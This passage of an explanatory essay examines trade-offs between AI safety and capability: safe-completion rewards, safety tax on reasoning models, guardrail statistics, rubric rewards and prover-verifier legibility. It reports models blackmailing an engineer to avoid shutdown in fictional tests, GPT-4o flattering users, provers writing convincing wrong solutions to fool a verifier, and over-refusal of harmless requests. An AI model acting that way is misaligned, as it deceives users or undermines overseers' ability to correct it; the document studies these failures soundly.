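Safety and helpfulness seem to conflict by nature, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. For years labs trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either comply in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this approach failed in OpenAI's o3. The model gave detailed specifications in reply to a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in blunter words.

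Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks a question that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a lawful alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training a model on the decision to refuse does little to steer it towards that third answer.

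Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with the new training was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious requests the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. However, a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a model trained to offer alternatives was almost certain to score higher.

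The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts on topics involving illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. However, when requests about illicit behaviour were malicious, the automated grader found that the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were mostly less serious.

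Much of the old trade-off between helpfulness and safety therefore came from treating refusal as the only safe response. Some conflict remains because a safe answer leaves out dangerous details that some people want.

### The safety tax on reasoning

The strongest evidence for a stubborn trade-off comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took one such model, s1.1-32B, and trained it to imitate 1,000 safe responses to harmful questions. One set of responses, DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same short piece of thinking and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics, other hard mathematics problems and graduate-level science:

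| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but left it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

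But their safety stage contained no reasoning problems, so it neither exercised nor rewarded the skill that declined. A model trained on a thousand examples of very short thinking may also learn to think briefly about everything. When they trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, both measures got worse, so there was no trade-off. Its science score fell by eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

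Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger loss in the smaller s1.1-7B, whose average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal. They suspected that the safety examples did too much damage because their style was foreign to the model, so they had the model rephrase each example in its own words and trained it on the rewritten set. Accuracy then fell only to 48.7%, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss, while the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) likewise reports a better balance when models generate their own safety examples.

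Reinforcement learning seems to harm reasoning less than imitation does. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared the two on models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that imitation degraded reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies had reduced the trade-off, but a slight one remained.

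Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further by rewarding both safety and reasoning. Their method trains on harmful requests and on mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems, each with its own reward. It also uses a one-sided form of PCGrad, which removes any part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, both averages rose.

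The 7-billion-parameter model lost more in coding than its average score suggests. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and small gains on other tests offset a little under half of that loss. Without the reasoning problems, the coding score would have been 30.1, so including them prevented some of the loss but not all of it. With the reasoning problems but without the change to the gradients, the score was 32.5. The projection is guaranteed not to harm reasoning only if the steps are very small, and only for reasoning as the training problems measure it.

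The safer model also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Averaged over three tests, it refused 47.7% of them, compared with 4.7% for the original model. When Sun and colleagues added such requests to training and rewarded the model for answering them, the rate dropped to 22.3%, which is still almost five times the original. The average score on two safety tests fell slightly, from 99.0 to 96.1.

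### Fixing ten alignment failures

Improving a reward takes many attempts, and AI systems can now make them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each of ten failures, including deception, flattery, prejudice and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. The agents proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on one graphics processor.

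The main score was the geometric mean of the progress on three to five safety benchmarks, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect result. A method that closes 70% of the gap on one benchmark but makes no progress on another scores zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. The study also disqualified methods that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

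Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect safety scores. They also worked for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The claim that they preserved capability needs more qualification. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight cases out of ten, and school mathematics in seven, although the method against reward hacking lowered mathematics scores by ten points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these falls disqualified a method, because with only 200 test prompts a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. If training had no effect on this skill and the cases were independent, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about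 one in a thousand. The cases shared five starting models and one set of prompts, so the true odds are less extreme, but the most likely explanation is still that training reduced this skill.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team worked on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and was scored on only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, methods could easily raise the score by making the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Without that check, the agents would have appeared to make far more progress than they had.

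Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data to reduce all ten failures together, and the rules excluded any solution that significantly worsened one of them. After about 60 hours, the best solution reached an alignment score of 65% with only about 2,400 training examples, close to the released model's 72%. However, the score came from the same kind of audit that Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for, so it is weaker evidence of general progress.

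### When only the test score improves

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is about that weakness. In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of such tests.

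The researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. Misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations.

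A very different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice rather than choosing how to act itself. The model did as well on the original test after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also had the best overall result of the models compared on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. These gains depended on the quality of the advice. Misbehaviour on the original test rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

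The model behaved better in dilemmas like the ones it had trained on, so it was not gaming a metric, but the improvement did not carry over to the audits. This is as misleading as gaming would be for a lab studying a trade-off. For example, a model trained on a prose metric might write clear summaries of the kind in its training set and remain hard to follow everywhere else.

### How to diagnose a trade-off

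Suppose a lab's coding model has improved at code while its prose has got worse, as happened with GPT-5.2. The lab can look for the cause by going back to the model as it was before the loss and training it in several ways:

1. Repeat the original training, with the reward for code alone, to see how much results vary by chance.
2. Add a metric for prose to the reward and train with the same amount of computing power.
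3. Keep the original metrics and add effort, such as more computing power, better-tuned training or more examples of good prose to imitate.
4. If the prose metric helps prose but hurts code, combine it with the extra effort, and try several weights.

The lab then tests every model on measures not used in training. Readers could compare the models' prose explanations without knowing which model wrote them, and experienced programmers could review the models' code for new tasks.

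| Result on the new measures | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The prose metric improves prose, and code holds steady | The reward had left prose out |
| Extra effort improves prose without any new metric, and code holds steady | The lab had put too little effort into prose |
| The prose metric's own score rises, but readers notice no improvement | The metric is a poor proxy, or the gain is confined to familiar tasks |
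| The prose metric helps prose and hurts code, but extra effort restores the code | Both are attainable, at a higher cost |
| Better prose still costs code at every weight and budget tried | The two probably conflict, at least with current methods |

More than one cause can be present. If the new metric and the extra effort each help, the lab had both neglected prose and failed to measure it. Damani and colleagues ran experiments similar to the first two comparisons. Adding confidence to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error, while asking for more analysis under the old reward hardly changed it. This suggests that the cause was a missing metric. Chen and colleagues found a case where the training method mattered more. On flattery, imitation with freely chosen data closed at most 4.5% of the gap, whereas agents free to use any method closed 26.4% with the same benchmarks and computing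 budget per attempt.

A comparison at the same amount of computing power must account for the length of the outputs. The reward for confidence made answers nearly three times as long, so each training step took more computing power, and the same number of steps used more in total.

The lab should also hold one quality fixed when it compares models, for example by measuring how well each one codes once its prose reaches a given standard. Otherwise a model that has only moved along the frontier, with better prose and worse code, could look like an improvement. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a similar approach when it defines the alignment tax as the capability lost in bringing a model up to a fixed safety target.

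Small tests will miss moderate losses. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a test with 200 prompts could detect only a drop of about 12 points or more. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a drop of 3 points would take about 3,200. A measure also stops being independent once the lab uses it to choose between models. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to pick which method to test further, so they kept a separate set of audits for the final check.

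## What do guardrails change?

A guardrail can stop a lab from losing one quality unnoticed while it improves another, but it does not make the two easier to achieve together. How well a guardrail works depends on where the lab sets the limit, how much the lab tests, and whether the metric measures the right quality. In April 2025 OpenAI had no guardrail against flattery, and it released a version of GPT-4o that praised almost anything its users said.

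### Guardrails in online experiments

Technology companies developed guardrail metrics for A/B tests, which give one random group of users a new version of a product and another group the old one. Ideally a single metric, called the overall evaluation criterion, decides which version is better. It may be a weighted sum of several measures. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) points out that such metrics must be measurable within the short time an experiment lasts. Microsoft tracks guardrail metrics separately because they do not clearly show whether a feature has succeeded, according to *A dirty dozen* (2017).

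*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrails. Suppose a change is meant to get people to play more music. Spotify can add minutes of podcasts played as a guardrail. The change then need not increase podcast listening, but it must not reduce it by more than a set margin.

### The price of a threshold

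A second objective always rewards further improvement, whereas a guardrail asks for nothing more once the metric has reached its threshold. Suppose the frontier between coding and writing follows this curve for writing scores of 40 and above:

coding = 88 − (writing − 40)²/50

The earlier models A (80 on coding, 60 on writing) and B (70 on both) lie on it. If the lab maximises coding subject to a minimum writing score, the minimum determines which model it gets:

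| Minimum writing score | Best coding score | Coding lost per extra point of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88 | 0 |
| 50 | 86 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 70 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 56 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the rate at which coding performance falls as the lab raises the minimum for writing. A minimum of 40 or less doesn't reduce coding performance, because the best coder already writes that well. On a smooth curve like this one, a Lagrange multiplier settles at the same rate during training.

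A weighted sum that counts a point of writing as 0.8 points of coding would select the same model as a minimum of 60. So a lab that sets a threshold also sets an exchange rate between the two skills, even if nobody has calculated it. The lab can estimate the rate by trying several thresholds. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, gives the example of keeping a shop's goods in stock without letting inventory exceed a budget. Running the search with different budgets traces out the frontier between availability and inventory.

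The two approaches give different results when the frontier moves. Suppose better training data raises the writing score of every model on the curve by ten points and leaves its coding score unchanged. With the weighted sum, the lab gets a model that scores 80 on coding and 70 on writing. With a minimum of 60 for writing, it gets one that scores 86 on coding and 60 on writing, so only coding has improved. A minimum suits a quality that people need only up to a point, such as a page loading within a second. A lab that wants its models' writing to keep improving has to raise the minimum from time to time or make writing an objective.

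### False alarms and missed harm

The simplest guardrail blocks a release if a metric falls by a statistically significant amount. At the usual 5% level, a harmless change has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. With ten independent guardrails, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Testing each guardrail at the 0.5% level brings that back to about 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect. Suppose the old model passes 90% of a set of prompts and the new one truly passes 87%. If the lab tests each model on separate prompts, its chances of detecting the fall on one guardrail are roughly:

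| Prompts per model | Tested at 5% | Tested at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 66% |

With 200 prompts, the lab will usually find no significant decline, and it may wrongly conclude that nothing got worse.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the metric has fallen by at least the margin and passing the release only if the data rule that out. Suppose the margin is three points and both models pass exactly 90% of 200 prompts. The uncertainty in the difference is about five points, so the test cannot rule out a fall of three, and the guardrail blocks the release. A lab that tests too little therefore delays a good model instead of shipping a bad one. If the two models are equally good, testing each on about 1,240 prompts gives the new one an 80% chance of passing.

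Several such tests together can block most harmless changes. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. They therefore make each test more powerful. Spotify also requires a significant gain on at least one success metric, which makes eleven requirements, so they divide the acceptable 20% risk of wrongly rejecting a change by eleven. Each guardrail then needs a 98.2% chance of passing a harmless change, which in the example takes about 2,800 prompts per model. The 5% significance level needs no correction, because a harmful change has to pass every guardrail, including the one for the metric it damages.

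Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any of these metrics shows a statistically significant fall. A very large experiment might detect such a fall of only one point when the margin is three. The metric would then pass the non-inferiority test, but the rule would still block the change.

OpenAI's safety reports show why the choice of test matters. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight kinds of disallowed content and calls the two "comparable" wherever the difference is not statistically significant. This includes hateful content, where the safety score fell from 0.904 to 0.827.

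For extremism, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, and OpenAI also did not mark this fall as significant. If each prompt counts equally, the published scores fit a set of 53 prompts, of which the new model failed three. After a perfect score by the previous model, the new model would have needed to fail at least six prompts, or 11%, for OpenAI's test to count the fall as significant at the 5% level. Three failures in 53 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so the new model would have failed a non-inferiority test that allowed a fall of up to five points.

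Comparing each model only with the last one also lets small losses accumulate. On sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810. The last drop was not significant, but the total drop was more than 11 points. OpenAI built these tests from cases its models already handled badly, so the scores do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. A fixed baseline, such as the best earlier model, would still have made the decline harder to overlook.

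### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it also included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people towards impulsive actions.

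In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 and described the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

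A weighted sum with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than an honest one on the primary reward and three points more on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.76 and 0.24 reduces its lead to 0.04, and a second change of the same size, to 0.72 and 0.28, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.12. A team that tested the changes separately would have missed the problem, because either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead.

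The update then passed OpenAI's review. Its scores on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific these concerns were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's impressions.

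Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a roughly 24-hour rollback to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. Going back to a version without the flattery would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so the repair also involved a trade-off.

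A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem. Users noticed it within two days, so the effect was large, and a few hundred prompts are enough to detect a large effect. But the test would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to let it overrule the A/B results.

### Did OpenAI keep to its new rules?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough metric or testers' judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

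OpenAI tested its next major release for sycophancy, as it had promised. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B results are more convincing than the offline scores because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which made it an objective as well as a check.

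Later reports extend the checks to related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model and introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance. OpenAI has also published safety results for smaller updates, as in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which fits its promise to announce them.

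It is harder to tell whether bad results now stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 with statistically significant declines in scores on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although its reviewers judged the exploitation failures to be of low severity. It released GPT-5.5 Instant with significant declines on gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806), but added a separate filter for graphic erotic content and restricted both categories for users it believed to be under 18. These declines concern disallowed content, which the 2025 promises did not directly cover, but they show that a significant decline does not automatically block a launch at OpenAI. Its guardrails leave room for judgement, whereas Spotify's rule gives a definite recommendation.

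OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest case of the company holding a model back. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then used those failures to build new tests. By September 2026, it required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. Both decisions concerned the risk of unwanted actions, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would delay a popular chatbot because a few testers found its personality off.

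### Do better guardrails remove trade-offs?

Better guardrails can remove losses that a lab would have avoided if it had known about them. If another model could write better with the same coding score, requiring a minimum writing score forces the lab to look for that model. But if better writing requires worse coding, the minimum only determines how much coding performance the lab gives up.

Improvements in both objectives have to come from something other than guardrails. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI attributes its progress on safety largely to changes in training, including how it chooses data and grades answers. A limit on refusals could have revealed a rise in refusals of harmless requests, but it could not have produced both improvements.

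Guardrails also left a conflict unsettled after the GPT-4o update. GPT-5 flattered people less, and some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but some of them protested, partly because they found its successor colder, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. This does not prove that a model must flatter people to seem warm, because GPT-5 may have been short of the frontier, in which case OpenAI could have made it kinder without making it less honest.

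To reduce flattery without losing warmth, a lab needs a metric that separates the two, and existing metrics often fail to do so. *FIGS* (2026), which aims to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, criticises an older test called SycEval. In SycEval, a model answers a factual question and a challenger disputes the answer. Any switch between right and wrong counts as sycophancy, so a model is penalised for correcting a real mistake after a valid objection. A model that gives a correct answer still passes if it adds undeserved praise. SycEval would therefore have missed much of what users disliked about GPT-4o, since praising a bad business idea doesn't change a factual answer.

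*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a similar weakness in a check based on refusals. The refusal score explained at most 35% of the variation in how severe the judges found the sycophancy, at any threshold. The audit also tested adding instructions against sycophancy to the prompt. One direct instruction reduced average severity from 2.21 to 1.16, while an elaborate reasoning procedure reduced it only to 1.42. Their refusal scores were nearly the same, at 99.90% and 99.39%, so a lab that relied on the refusal check could have chosen the less effective remedy without noticing.

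A guardrail relies on a proxy metric, so it too can be over-optimised, especially if training pushes the model to meet the limit. If a penalty depends on an imperfect detector, training may also reward the model for going undetected.

Some guardrails are separate programs that inspect a model's outputs and block the unacceptable ones. They have their own trade-off, because a stricter filter stops more attacks but also more legitimate requests. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose instructions for a judge model that acts as the filter. The aim is to pass as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit with high probability.

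Tighter limits on a filter's miss rate take more evidence to certify. A filter that misses 5% of attacks has slightly less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so 59 attacks without a miss are enough to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence. A 1% limit takes 299 attacks without a miss. A lab that tries many versions of the instructions on the same attacks needs even more, because one version may catch them all by luck.

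For some rules, no filter can be perfect, however much evidence the lab collects. One example is a rule against programs that run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will run forever, so a filter that always reaches a verdict must sometimes block a permitted program or pass a forbidden one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models and concludes that, for such rules, whoever sets the policy must choose between blocking too much and passing too much, and should be open about the choice. The result does not set a minimum average error, so a filter can still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

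## How can training reach qualities that no machine can check?

Training can reach qualities that no machine can check by using a substitute for human judgement, usually a preference model, a judge model or a rubric. These substitutes work best when experts can write down what a good answer must contain. With any of them, training favours outputs that score well, whether or not people benefit. How easily a lab can notice when high-scoring outputs don't benefit people depends on why no machine can check the quality.

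### Why some qualities resist checking

People can check some of these qualities, but doing so is expensive. Code is maintainable if other programmers can understand it and change it safely. An experienced programmer who knows the project can usually judge this by reading the code, but reading takes time, and reinforcement learning may need judgements on hundreds of thousands of outputs. A lab can instead pay for a few hundred expert reviews and use them to test a cheaper way to judge the code.

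Competent people disagree about prose style. One editor cuts a sentence that another would keep, and both can give good reasons. Hiring more editors gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but the lab still has to decide whose taste its model should follow.

People can tell whether an idea was fruitful only years later, once others have built on it or dropped it. A lab can't wait that long to reward a model, so it has to base the reward on a forecast. It could test a judge model on old ideas whose outcomes are known, but those outcomes are probably in the judge's training data, so the judge might do well by recalling them rather than predicting them.

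Maintainability also takes time to judge fully. A reviewer can spot tangled code today, but how hard the code is to change becomes clear only when somebody has to change it.

### From human judgement to a reward

A preference model is a reward model like the one OpenAI trained for InstructGPT, a network that learns from people's choices between answers. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

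1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

When two answers have equal scores, the network predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Once these predictions are good enough, the lab uses the network's score as the reward for new answers that no person has read.

The formula treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 60% of readers prefer terse explanations and 40% prefer fuller ones. The network learns to score terse explanations about 0.4 points higher, and training that only maximises the score makes every explanation terse. The minority never get the explanations they prefer, although the model could have served both groups by asking readers what they wanted. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference models also tend to pick up superficial features such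 as length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who compared the responses.

A judge model needs no comparisons. The lab shows an existing language model the prompt and the answer, asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. This is quick to set up, but the instruction doesn't define what counts as good, so two answers can both get a 7 for unrelated reasons.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at the data company Scale AI, used this procedure:

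1. A strong language model reads a prompt and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that prompt alone.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. A judge model checks each answer against the criteria.
5. The results become rewards, and GRPO makes the better answers more likely.

In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls avoided, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

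A rubric for explaining a bug fix might have one criterion of each kind. The explanation should name the cause of the bug (essential), avoid mentioning tests that nobody ran (pitfall), describe how the fix works (important) and give an example (optional). The weights add up to 2.9. An explanation that lacks only the example gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. One that names the wrong cause but meets the other three criteria still gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, even though it misleads the reader.

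In another version, the judge model sees the whole rubric and gives one rating, so it can fail an answer that gets the cause wrong even if the rest is right. This version gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret, but brittle and hard to tune.

### What rubrics have achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians:

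| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics and reference answers both helped. A rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required.

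HealthBench may overstate the benefit because it scores by rubric, as the training did. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, avoids this problem. On that test, Gunjal and colleagues found that training on rubrics improved scores by up to 7%, in relative terms, over training on plain ratings.

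Rubrics can also work alongside machine-checkable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used checkable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can penalise spurious steps that a reward for the final answer would not penalise.

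Training with rubrics suits medicine and science because experts agree on much of what a good answer contains. Prose style has no such agreed answer, so a style rubric records its author's taste, and training makes the model apply that taste consistently.

### The legibility experiment

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model only for correctness affects the readability of its outputs. OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final answers.

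The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People had judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

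To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A large prover was told at random to be helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds. The sneaky solutions showed the kinds of errors the verifier missed, while the helpful ones had to be clear enough for a much weaker model to recognise as correct.

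By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. But it was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

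Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

The order of priorities also mattered. The best reward put convincingness first, with a flat penalty for any solution less convincing than average. Rewarding convincingness only when the answer suited the role worked less well, whereas in the GDPO experiments, giving the side reward only for correct answers worked best. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their conditional reward let the helpful and sneaky solutions drift into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot errors. They also say they may not have tuned it well.

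The same study shows how training exploits a judge. When its only reward was the verifier's score, the prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and in early rounds its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on such solutions generally made it harder to fool. But making a judge harder to fool does not necessarily make text easier for people to read. In a small pilot study with design flaws, people did not get significantly better at judging the prover's solutions from round to round.

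### Can a separate step avoid the tax?

Kirchner and colleagues thought their results might overstate the trade-off, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model work freely and training another to rewrite its solution for readers.

Kim and Lee tried this with Llama-2-7b. They first trained a solver for correctness alone. Then they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions, with a reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing a small verifier. A sneaky translator again supplied convincing wrong solutions. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

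| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained on the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This is less surprising given that the training rewarded the translator for copying the answer. Kim and Lee found that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people find them easier to follow. They also note that the single model could not reason before it wrote its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

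A rewritten solution can help a reader check the answer, but it may not show how the solver found it. The translator could give tidy reasons for a number that the solver reached in some other way.

### Learning what the judge rewards

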